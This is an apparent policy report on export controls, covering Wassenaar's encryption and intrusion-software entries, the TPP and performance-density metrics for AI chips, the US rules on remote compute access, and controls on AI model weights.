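Encryption software scrambles data with a secret number called a key. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible value, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of values. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many. Key length is a good parameter for a control list because it is a whole number that anyone can check.

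In the 1990s the United States tried to use export rules to shape the whole encryption market. From 1996 it let companies export encryption of any strength, after a one-time review, if the product allowed someone other than the user to recover the key. It also let companies sell 56-bit products without this feature until January 1999, on the understanding that they would develop products that had it. US officials spent two years trying to bring the other members' controls up to date.

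At their plenary of 2–3 December 1998, the 33 members agreed to lift controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits, and on the encryption in DVD players and home cordless phones. They also agreed to control mass-market products with keys above 64 bits, meaning software or hardware that shops sell to the public and that buyers can install without much help. Such products had been largely exempt from the common controls until then, and the US government described the change as closing a loophole.

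The German government gave its public almost the opposite account. In a statement circulated in English as *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), it said that the members had relaxed the controls and prevented restrictions on encryption, and that key recovery was not coming. Both accounts were defensible, because most products became easier to export while strong mass-market products became subject to licensing. The Americans could say they had gained the authority to require licences, and the Germans could say that nothing obliged them to refuse one. Governments that want different things can support the same consensus text if each decides on its own licences.

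According to the German statement, the controls applied to keys of "at least" 56 and 64 bits, whereas the US announcement freed products with 56-bit keys. The Data Encryption Standard, the most widely used cipher of the time, had 56-bit keys, so the German wording would have left it under control. The US version is more likely to be accurate, since later US regulations refer to mass-market keys "exceeding" 64 bits.

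The Internet Architecture Board and the group that steers internet standards deplored the new mass-market limit in IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998). They estimated that a company or criminal gang could, after a modest investment in equipment, break a 64-bit cipher in less than a day for about $2,500. They also argued that small countries would suffer most, because they might lack the market and the expertise to develop their own encryption, and that insecure computers in those countries would endanger everyone who communicated with them. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey of national laws by a coalition of civil liberties groups, found that governments were generally relaxing their rules but that the 1998 agreement might reverse some of this.

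The United States refused few licence applications for encryption products. In the 1999 fiscal year it processed 1,749, of which it approved 1,517, worth about $3.7 billion, and refused 20, worth about $13 million. It returned the other 212 without a decision. These figures suggest that by then the licensing system mainly delayed sales and collected information about them. However, the control may also have deterred companies from applying for sales that they expected officials to refuse, and some companies weakened their products to avoid the rules.

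The mass-market limit did not last long. In January 2000 the United States simplified its rules and ended reporting for common products such as browsers and email programs. In December 2000 Wassenaar's members dropped the 64-bit ceiling, so mass-market products could qualify for the exemption whatever their key length. National rules took longer to catch up, and in 2015 US regulations still required a government review of mass-market software with keys above 64 bits before it could be released from the stricter controls.

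Encryption is still on the list, and the 56-bit figure still applies to products outside the exemptions, such as specialised equipment for corporate or government networks. Members also control tools for defeating or bypassing security. The United States allows most encryption exports under a standing exception to its licence requirement, often with a review or report. Members had to keep changing the figure in the computer entry as machines got faster, but for encryption they kept the 56-bit figure and exempted nearly everything that ordinary people buy.

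### Intrusion software

The 2013 controls had a narrower target. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), governments wanted to require export licences for internet monitoring centres and the spyware that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies. The Wassenaar members added both to the dual-use list in December 2013. The control on internet monitoring systems caused little dispute, partly because it applied only to products that performed every function named in the entry.

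To control spyware, the members first defined "intrusion software" as software designed or modified to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. The software must also extract data, alter data, or change the normal course of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and a few other ordinary tools.

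The members controlled the equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. In export law, "technology" means technical information, such as instructions, designs and know-how. The members did not control intrusion software itself, because doing so would have made any traveller with an infected laptop a criminal.

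The intrusion software controls caused trouble because people who defend computers do many of the same things as people who attack them. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's routers. To prove that the flaw is serious, she writes code that gets past a router's defences and makes the router run a command. She then sends the code and an explanation to the company's engineers. The code fits the definition of intrusion software, and the explanation could count as technology for developing it.

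The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft of the US version, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015), confirmed that the entry reached this far. The new controls would cover products for penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its own network, and proprietary research on how to exploit weaknesses in computers. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, and almost none of the usual exceptions would apply.

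Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. Anyone who reports a new flaw has found a flaw of this kind. The researcher would have needed a licence to tell only the company that could fix the problem, but she could have published her findings without one, because US controls do not apply to published information.

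The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked for comments. Among other things, it asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research and how many licences they would need for "deemed exports", which happen when someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague. It received almost 300 comments. According to the bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said that the text was too broad and technically inaccurate, that it would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. Privacy International, which wanted governments to regulate the spyware trade, also found that the draft lacked clear protection for researchers.

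The controls did reach too far, so companies' interest in avoiding licences doesn't account for the objection. Much of the overreach was in the Wassenaar text itself, and BIS could not fix it by changing the US draft. The United States therefore went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text.

In December 2017 the members published three main changes:

- The entries on equipment and software now refer to "command and control", to describe more precisely the tools that attackers use to direct software on a victim's machine.
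- The control on technology no longer applies to information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
- The software entry excludes products that provide only basic updates and upgrades.

The second change would cover the researcher in Boston. It also departs from the members' own advice against "subjective" controls. Her explanation of a flaw is exempt if she sends it to the manufacturer for repair but controlled if she sells it to a spyware company. The members evidently could not find a technical parameter to separate the two cases, so they wrote the purpose into the entry.

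BIS took almost four more years to issue its rule, in October 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022) records that BIS then postponed the start from January 2022. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*. That was more than eight years after the members had agreed the original entry. The delay left fewer products uncontrolled than the dates suggest, because many of these products also contained encryption and already came under the encryption rules.

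The final US version is much less restrictive than the draft. An exception lets companies send the listed items to most countries without a licence. It does not apply to government buyers in a long list of countries or to many private buyers in a shorter list. An exporter also cannot use it if it has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020, worth about $39 million, in the existing categories that the rule affected. Only 120, worth about $1.9 million, would have needed a licence. BIS had no comparable count for the new spyware entries, so the true number needing a licence could be higher.

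The resulting US control depends heavily on who the buyer is and what the buyer intends to do. Another member could apply the same entry much more strictly or loosely.

### Drafting, diffusion and commercial pressure

Bad drafting mattered most for intrusion software. The members described a technique that both attackers and defenders use, and security researchers found the problem as soon as they read the text as a rule that would apply to them. Because proposals are confidential, people outside a few firms and ministries may not see an entry properly until the plenary has adopted it. A public consultation before the vote might have caught the problem four years earlier. A government could hold one on its own draft before submitting it.

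Drafting was a smaller part of the trouble with computers. MTOPS had faults, which the members fixed in 2005. They still had to keep raising the limit, because ordinary processors kept getting faster and buyers could connect as many of them as they liked, and no formula would have prevented that. Industry contributed to the revision through a committee of company and government experts, which developed APP and supported its adoption by Wassenaar. But officials also had their own evidence that the old limit covered machines anyone could assemble, so the change was not simply a favour to manufacturers.

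The outcome for encryption is harder to attribute to one cause. The drafting was clear, apart from the disagreement over "at least". Software companies wanted to sell strong products, online shops needed them, and governments such as Germany's took their side. The methods were also in the open literature and a competent programmer anywhere could write the software, so companies could plausibly say that a sale they lost would go to a foreign rival. Commercial pressure probably decided when the mass-market limit was dropped, but the limit would have been difficult to keep in any case because people could copy the software so easily.

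AI shares features with all three. AI chips resemble computers in that their speed can be measured and a chip fast enough to be restricted soon becomes ordinary. A model's weights are closer to encryption software, since anyone who has the file can easily copy it. A control on what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, would face the same problem as the 2013 control on intrusion software, because defenders want the same ability. AI chips differ from earlier computers in that only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, whereas in 2005 buyers could get around the limit on computers with cheap processors from many sources.

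### Useful delay or failure

The three entries can be seen as failures because the members set limits, the technology passed them, and the members then relaxed them. In the meantime, companies paid for licences, internet users got weaker encryption than they could have had, and security researchers spent years fighting a rule meant to protect people from spyware. The targets often obtained the technology by other means. China, for example, had fast clusters by 2005 despite years of computer controls.

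Defenders of the controls would reply that a limit on fast-moving technology is supposed to rise. The aim is to keep a gap between what members' own armed forces and laboratories can use and what others can buy, and a limit that follows the market can do this for years. On this view, members maintained the controls by repeatedly raising the APP limit, which freed ordinary machines from licensing but still required licences for the most capable ones. Even a short delay can be useful if the controlling governments use the time well.

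The delay argument is strongest for computers, where the control covered an identifiable class of special-order machines from a few makers and the members adjusted it regularly. It is difficult to know how much delay the control caused, because nobody can observe what Chinese or other buyers would have done without it, and the military value of the machines they didn't get is mostly secret. The argument is weaker for encryption. Any gain to intelligence agencies came with weaker security for ordinary users, including those in the member states, and the strict mass-market limit lasted only two years. For intrusion software, the first text threatened to delay defenders as much as spyware vendors. The revised text is more sensible and lets officials stop a sale to an abusive government, though the value of that power depends on how often they use it.

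The members revised their controls by consensus, though with delays. They agreed on a new computer formula within a year, dropped the mass-market limit after two, and repaired the intrusion software entry after two years of negotiation. Russia accepted all of these changes, but most of them relaxed controls, and all came before 2022. An AI entry with a badly chosen limit might need to be loosened or tightened. Russia would have little reason to block a looser limit, but it could block a tighter one, leaving the original text in place.

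## Controlling the chips that train AI, and computing rented abroad

The Wassenaar entry for computers barely covers AI chips. The United States wrote a separate entry for them in October 2022, and the EU added one in 2025. Both entries apply to individual chips, but training a frontier model takes thousands. A developer who cannot buy the chips can also rent them in another country. In November 2026 the United States extended its rules to those rentals, mostly by requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

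### Measuring an AI chip

Training a model consists mostly of one small calculation that the chips repeat an enormous number of times. They multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which engineers call a multiply-accumulate. The full formula for total processing performance (TPP) starts from this calculation:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on their data sheets. The bit length is that of the numbers the chip multiplies, or of the longer number if their lengths differ. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

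A typical AI chip does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same at both bit lengths. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

Under the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), exporters calculate a chip's score from the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. They can therefore use a public data sheet, without the secret design details that made the old MTOPS measure hard to apply. They leave out speeds for "sparse" matrices, which are grids of numbers with many zeros. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, builds its products to skip some multiplications by zero, which doubles the advertised speed in favourable cases.

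The Commission's example gives two ways for a chip to reach the EU threshold of 6,000, which are 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is right, but the 16-bit figure is wrong, because 300 × 16 is only 4,800, which is the US threshold. The drafters probably adapted an American text and forgot to change the 16-bit figure.

### What performance density adds

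Suppose a control list had only a TPP limit of 4,800. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its circuits sit on a die, a piece of silicon, measuring 814 square millimetres. A manufacturer could divide them among four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and mount the chips on one board. None of the four would need a licence, and together they would have nearly the computing power of an H100.

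Performance density closes this loophole:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The H100's density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Each of the four smaller chips has a quarter of the TPP on a quarter of the area, so its density is also 19.4. If the list has a density limit of 5.92, the smaller chips exceed it too. To get below the limit, the manufacturer would have to spread the same performance over more than three times as much silicon, which costs more.

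The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which chipmakers use in advanced processes. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the density by adding a large, cheap die made with older technology.

The density limit still leaves a gap because it applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If the manufacturer divided the H100 into ten chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and be exempt. The buyer would then have to connect ten chips to do the work of one, and data moves more slowly between chips than within them, so using the gap would be expensive but still possible.

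The United States added a threshold for performance density after manufacturers found a way around its earlier limits. The October 2022 control list entry covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the original chips' arithmetic speed but had slower links. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those limits with thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

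### The US and EU thresholds

The main US limits, described by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), are in entry 3A090.a, while 3A090.b covers less dense chips. EU governments adopted their own entries outside the regimes' consensus and extended them on 20 November 2026.

| | US entry 3A090 | EU, from November 2025 | EU, from 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on TPP alone | 4,800 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
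| Lower limit for dense chips | TPP of 1,600 with density of 5.92 | None | TPP of 1,600 with density of 5.92 |
| Limits for less dense chips | TPP of 2,400 with density of 1.6, or TPP of 1,600 with density of 3.2 | None | None |
| Chips for uses other than data centres | Exempt below a TPP of 4,800 | No exemption | Exempt below a TPP of 6,000 |

Exporters of listed chips need individual licences only for some destinations. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 US exporters needed them for about 40 countries and for companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. EU exporters need authorisation for every destination outside the EU, but a standing authorisation covers eligible shipments to nine close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

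### Working chips through the lists

The next table is based on Nvidia's published speeds and die areas, except for the H20's die area, which Nvidia has not confirmed. The H20 appears to use the H100's die with much of its performance disabled.

| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | On the US list | On the EU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
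| H20 | Data centres, reduced for China | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No | No |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | Yes | Yes |
| A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Only since 20 November 2026 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Yes | No |

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the US limit and more than twice the EU limit, so it is controlled under both regardless of its performance density.

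The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 below the US threshold of 2,400. Its density of 2.9 is also just under the 3.2 that would separately bring it under US controls. The EU list doesn't cover it either, because its density is about half the required 5.92.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the US limits by reducing its arithmetic speed, but gave it fast memory, which matters for running a finished model. To produce each token for a single user, a chip must read the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each, the H20 reads 4 trillion bytes per second and needs about 17 milliseconds per token, while the standard H100 reads 3.35 trillion and needs about 21. The unlisted H20 is therefore slightly faster than the listed H100 at this job, although the H100 is much faster at training or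 serving many users at once.

In April 2025 the US government, acting alone, told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Wassenaar members would have had to renegotiate the control list entry to make the same change.

The RTX 5090, the top gaming card of Nvidia's 2025 generation, performs 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP of 6,704 is above both limits, and neither list exempts gaming products at that level. The United States has a licence exception for such products, but exporters to China must notify BIS to use it. Nvidia also made a version for the Chinese market, the RTX 5090D, with a TPP of about 4,750, just under the American limit of 4,800.

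The US and EU lists have differed on the other two chips. The A100, one of the main chips for training AI before the H100, was on the US list for years before the EU covered it, and its density is barely high enough for the new EU band. The RTX 4090 is still on the US list but not the EU one, because its TPP is between 4,800 and 6,000 and Nvidia sells it for gaming. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,500 and a low density would also need a US licence for some sales but could be exported from the EU without one.

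These differences matter less for Nvidia's products than they appear to in the table, because the United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. A European dealer who sells an RTX 4090 to China may have to follow US rules even though EU law requires nothing. The differences would matter more for a European chip that contained no American technology.

### The data-centre note and civilian buyers

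The EU's new band, with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 6,000, applies only to chips designed for data centres, so it spares people who buy graphics cards for games, film editing or engineering drawings. It does little for civilian buyers who run their equipment in a data centre, where most AI chips end up. According to the National Law Review, the definition of a data centre covers facilities that centrally house, connect and operate equipment to store, process or transmit data, together with their power and climate systems.

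Suppose a hospital group in Brazil wants eight A100s to analyse scans. Its European supplier has needed a licence for such a sale since 20 November 2026. If the group buys RTX 4090s instead, the supplier doesn't need one. An army could also buy RTX 4090s for its drone programme without the supplier needing a licence under the list, though a catch-all control might still apply. The list treats both buyers the same because the note depends on what the maker designed the product for.

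Exempting gaming chips is still a reasonable way to reduce the number of licences. Shops that sell them don't have to investigate their customers, and officials can examine the large orders that data-centre operators usually place. The US exemption depends on whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres, which is easier to check because marketing material is public.

The EU's older entry, for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, has no such note. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card rose from 5,285 to 6,704 in one generation, and cheaper cards will probably pass the limit too. The EU will then have to raise the limit, extend the exemption or require licences for ordinary gaming products, much as Wassenaar's members had to keep adjusting the computer entry.

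### What a limit on single chips leaves out

The list classifies each chip individually, so a university that buys one H100 and a company that buys 16,000 are buying the same listed item. Only the company's order, with a total TPP of about 253 million, could train a frontier model. The same problem arises below the threshold, where seven H20s have a higher combined TPP than one H100 but remain unlisted.

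Licensing officials can correct for this because an application states the quantity. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 offered case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to the class of the H200, a successor to the H100. Its conditions included a cap on a product's total shipments to China and Macau, set at 50% of those to US customers, and a requirement that the Chinese recipient screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. An item list could not contain these conditions because neither describes the chip.

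Renting avoids the list altogether. Until recently, a data-centre operator in Malaysia could usually import H100s without a US licence if it was not Chinese-owned. A company in Shenzhen could then rent them and train a model remotely.

This became a large business. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the world's ten largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smuggling chips through these countries to China would also raise their imports, so the import figures can't show how much of the computing was rented.

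### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control the total computing power in most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) extended licensing for advanced chips to every country and divided the world into three tiers. It also controlled the weights of some models.

Companies could send chips fairly freely to 18 allied countries. China, Russia and the other embargoed countries stayed under the strictest rules. Every other country had a cap, which the Bureau of Industry and Security expressed in total processing performance (TPP). The cap was usually 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count toward it.

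Approved data-centre operators could import more chips. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes two types of approval. "Universal" approval was open to companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries, and limited where they could put their computing power. "National" approval was open to companies from anywhere outside the embargoed group, subject to limits on TPP.

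The rule directly limited how many chips a country could accumulate, but someone had to keep a running total for each country and decide which allies to favour. More than half of Wassenaar's members, including Poland and Switzerland, were outside the list of 18, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing to that ranking by consensus.

The rule never took practical effect. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and several US partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026, including the country tiers, the caps and the control on weights. There is therefore no evidence of whether the caps would have worked.

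### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from embargoed places. These are Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as being from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

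The rule covers data centres in the embargoed countries and also some elsewhere. A data centre in Norway, for example, is covered if it rents enough computing to Chinese companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentioned only data centres in the embargoed countries.

#### The threshold

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of the listed chips. An H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to reach the threshold of 12 million. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, citing TechCrunch. It takes fewer chips if they are faster. Nvidia's B300 scores about 36,000 on its 8-bit speed and more on its 4-bit speed, so no more than 334 are needed.

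The threshold applies to the computing that restricted customers receive. An operator with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese companies is below it, while one with 800 that rents them all to Chinese companies is above it.

The limit is low for a rule meant to stop companies from training advanced models. The training run in the earlier example, which used 16,000 chips for a little over two months, would take almost four years on 758 chips. The threshold also covers a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s only to run a customer-service chatbot. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice this limit without a licence as a small order.

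A low threshold does make it harder to split a large training run among several operators. BIS also counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one. A customer who rents 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 at a linked site in Jakarta is therefore over the limit.

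A customer who splits the rental across unlinked sites might stay below the limit. This is a bigger loophole for running models than for training them. Separate copies of a finished model can easily run at different sites, but training one model across unconnected data centres is difficult because the chips have to exchange updates constantly.

#### Checking the customers

A server maker that wants to sell to an operator in Thailand, for example, has to obtain information about how the operator checks its customers, including whether anyone from the embargoed group directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A customer might be a start-up in Singapore with a parent in the Cayman Islands and a main shareholder in Shenzhen. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the server maker knew about a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In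 The Cloud* (2026).

The checks extend to the customer's own clients. If a French company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing can count as provided "for" the Chinese company. The server maker has no contract with the French company and may never have heard of it.

The obligation also continues after delivery. If an operator changes how it uses its existing chips so that Chinese customers receive more than the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorisation. This applies even to American operators and to operators that had no part in importing the chips. Operators that already served such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide case by case, but it had not explained its criteria when the rule came out.

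Operators are exempt if they file a report with BIS and provide the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as the next video in a social media app. The system must not generate new content. The exemption protects a huge civilian use of AI chips, but it depends on what the customer runs. The same chips need a licence once the customer starts training a chatbot on them, which the operator may find hard to notice.

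#### Five more countries, and the chip factories

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. About 45 countries are now subject to such a requirement, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more.

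A recipient in the five countries is exempt from this requirement if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The supplier must then report monthly on the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, though both are subject to the rule on restricted customers. BIS will consider how well each of the five countries runs its own export controls when it makes licence decisions.

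Another part of the rule concerns factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A factory may not know how fast a finished chip will be, so BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are on the list unless the factory can show otherwise. The new rule removes some ways of showing this for designers from countries BIS considers risky. Factories also need a licence to transfer listed chips for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, so here too the licence depends partly on who the company is. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

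#### Is renting an export?

BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore considers it uncertain whether existing law supports every part of the new rule.

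The bureau can reply that much of the rule still concerns physical chips, whose export it clearly may regulate based on their end use. That argument is strong for a new shipment to a data centre that plans to serve Chinese customers, but weaker for chips that have been in Malaysia for two years when only their remote users change.

BIS also says that part of this was already illegal. Since October 2023, its rules have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now interprets this to cover chips for a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and many companies had understood BIS's earlier advice to mean that renting was allowed. Law firms that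 advise the affected companies have an interest in a narrow reading, but BIS's earlier advice supports them.

### What a consensus list could adopt

Wassenaar's members could add TPP and performance density to their control list if they all agreed. Exporters can calculate both from the product, and the EU has already shown that the measures fit a European control list. The members would still have to agree on the thresholds, and even the United States and the EU chose different ones. They could also adopt the data-centre note, because it refers to the product's design and not to the buyer.

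Aggregate TPP is partly suitable. The old computer formula added up the processors in a single machine, and a new entry could do the same for a complete AI computer. Nvidia sells racks that join 72 B300s, with a total TPP of about 2.6 million at 8-bit speed and more at 4-bit. An entry could cover such a rack, but the rack's total is still well short of 12 million. If a buyer orders five racks from different suppliers and connects them later, no exporter has shipped the whole cluster, and officials would have to combine the orders to detect it.

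The rest of the November rule doesn't describe items. Applying the threshold for rentals requires knowing how much computing each customer uses and who ultimately owns that customer. Operators hold the usage records, but companies often have to supply the ownership records themselves. A government can demand both under its own law, but the Wassenaar secretariat cannot. The exemption for recommender systems would also go against the members' advice to avoid controls that depend on use.

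The United States relies on its claim to authority over chips that have left the country, even when they are built into foreign products. Most other governments have much less control once an export is complete. They could adopt the same list entry and still have no legal way to act when an operator in Thailand takes on a new customer.

Naming a group of countries would conflict with Wassenaar's founding promise that it is not directed against any state. None of the five newly added countries is a member, so they could not block such a decision. Russia, whose companies are among the restricted customers, is a member and could block it.

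The members could agree on something weaker, such as guidance on the questions a chip exporter should ask a data centre. They have already issued guidance on other subjects. Each government could then collect the answers under its own law. The guidance would help exporters in countries that have no rules on rentals yet. Sharing the answers through Wassenaar would be more delicate, because Russia is a member and would see which cloud customers other governments had reported as suspicious.

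## Controlling AI models: weights and online use

The Wassenaar lists have no entry for general-purpose AI models, so exporters have to work out whether older rules on software and technical information cover them. The United States and China have each drafted an entry for the weights of the largest models, but BIS never enforced the American one, and the Chinese one was still a proposal in late November 2026. Neither entry was written for customers who only use a model over the internet. In June 2026 the US government also tried to control that use, with a letter to a single company.

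### What the existing lists cover

Under the Wassenaar lists, a trained model can count as software or as technology. Members control some software by name, with technical parameters, and other software only if it is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item, according to SIPRI's analysis of how export controls apply to AI.

For technology, the test is whether the information is "required" for "achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of a listed item. Under the entry for lasers above 2,000 watts, for example, the design of the part that gets a laser past 2,000 watts is required technology, but the wiring diagram for its power button is not, even though nobody could use the laser without a power button.

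The definition of technical data includes "models", alongside blueprints, formulae and tables. A trained AI model could conceivably qualify, although the drafters almost certainly did not have AI models in mind. The same word has been in the US definition since at least 1996, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Suppose a defence company wants a thermal gun sight to pick out tanks automatically. It takes a published image-recognition algorithm, labels 200,000 thermal images of armoured vehicles, trains a model on them and installs the model in the sight. SIPRI suggests that exporters assess such a project stage by stage. The algorithm would rarely count as required, because it has so many other uses. The images are a borderline case, since the company chose and labelled them for this purpose. The trained model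 probably needs a licence, because the company designed it specially for a military item. Many arms producers build or commission their own data sets, which makes their models easier to classify.

A general-purpose model usually fails both tests. A developer who trains a language model on much of the public internet has not specially designed it for any listed item. The model may contain facts that would help an engineer build a powerful laser, but it also contains unrelated material such as recipes and legal advice. It would be hard to argue that the model as a whole is responsible for the laser exceeding 2,000 watts.

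The word "modified" narrows this gap a little. If the defence company fine-tunes (further trains) a general model on its own images to recognise tanks, the new version probably needs a licence. But the developer could have sold the company the general model without one. The company might also find an off-the-shelf model for counting vehicles in car parks that works well enough in the sight without any changes. SIPRI acknowledges this problem, and adds that controls could not cover all transfers of such products without seriously disrupting trade and AI development.

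The lists also generally exempt basic scientific research, software anyone can buy in ordinary shops, and anything in the public domain. A commercial model is unlikely to count as basic research. An open-weight model will often be in the public domain once its developer has posted it, though this can depend on the licence.

Catch-all controls can still apply to an unlisted model. According to SIPRI, they cover software and technology for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Neither Russia nor China is under a UN arms embargo, so a government that wants to keep a general model from their armed forces has to rely on sanctions or broader national rules.

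States also differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed". Two Wassenaar members could disagree about whether the same fine-tuned model needs a licence while both claim to be applying the common list.

### The American and Chinese thresholds

BIS avoided the question of design in entry 4E091, created as part of the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Its summary of the rule described the target as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", closed-weight meaning that the developer has not published the weights. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including any fine-tuning. The cluster of 16,000 chips in the earlier example would need about six months to perform that many operations. According to Mondaq, BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

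Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. An exception covered companies headquartered in the 18 allied countries, including their sites in most other places if they met storage conditions. BIS would normally have refused licences for everyone else. It also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers trained on certain chips subject to US rules.

The exemptions mattered as much as the threshold. Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model that took fewer operations to train than the largest published one. If a developer anywhere published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the effective threshold would immediately rise to that level without an amendment to the entry. This deals neatly with foreign availability. For computers, Wassenaar's members had to renegotiate the limit every time the machines on the market reached it.

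BIS also made an allowance for companies that fine-tune a published model and keep the result private. The extra training could use up to 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. A bank that added 2 × 10²⁵ operations to the published model above would be exempt. If it added 5 × 10²⁵, it would exceed the allowance and its model would have taken more operations to train than any published one, so the bank would need a licence to send the weights abroad.

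Because published weights are exempt, a developer needs a licence to send a controlled model to one customer in India, but can apparently post the same file for the whole world to download without one. The exemption makes sense for a file that anyone can already get, but that doesn't explain why it also covers first publication, the moment when control becomes impossible. Part of the reason is constitutional. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exemption for published material in US export rules to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model from being published would need a different kind of law.

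Nobody needed a licence under 4E091, because BIS never enforced it. When BIS removed the entry in November 2026, it also dropped its claim to authority over foreign-trained weights, according to Holland & Knight.

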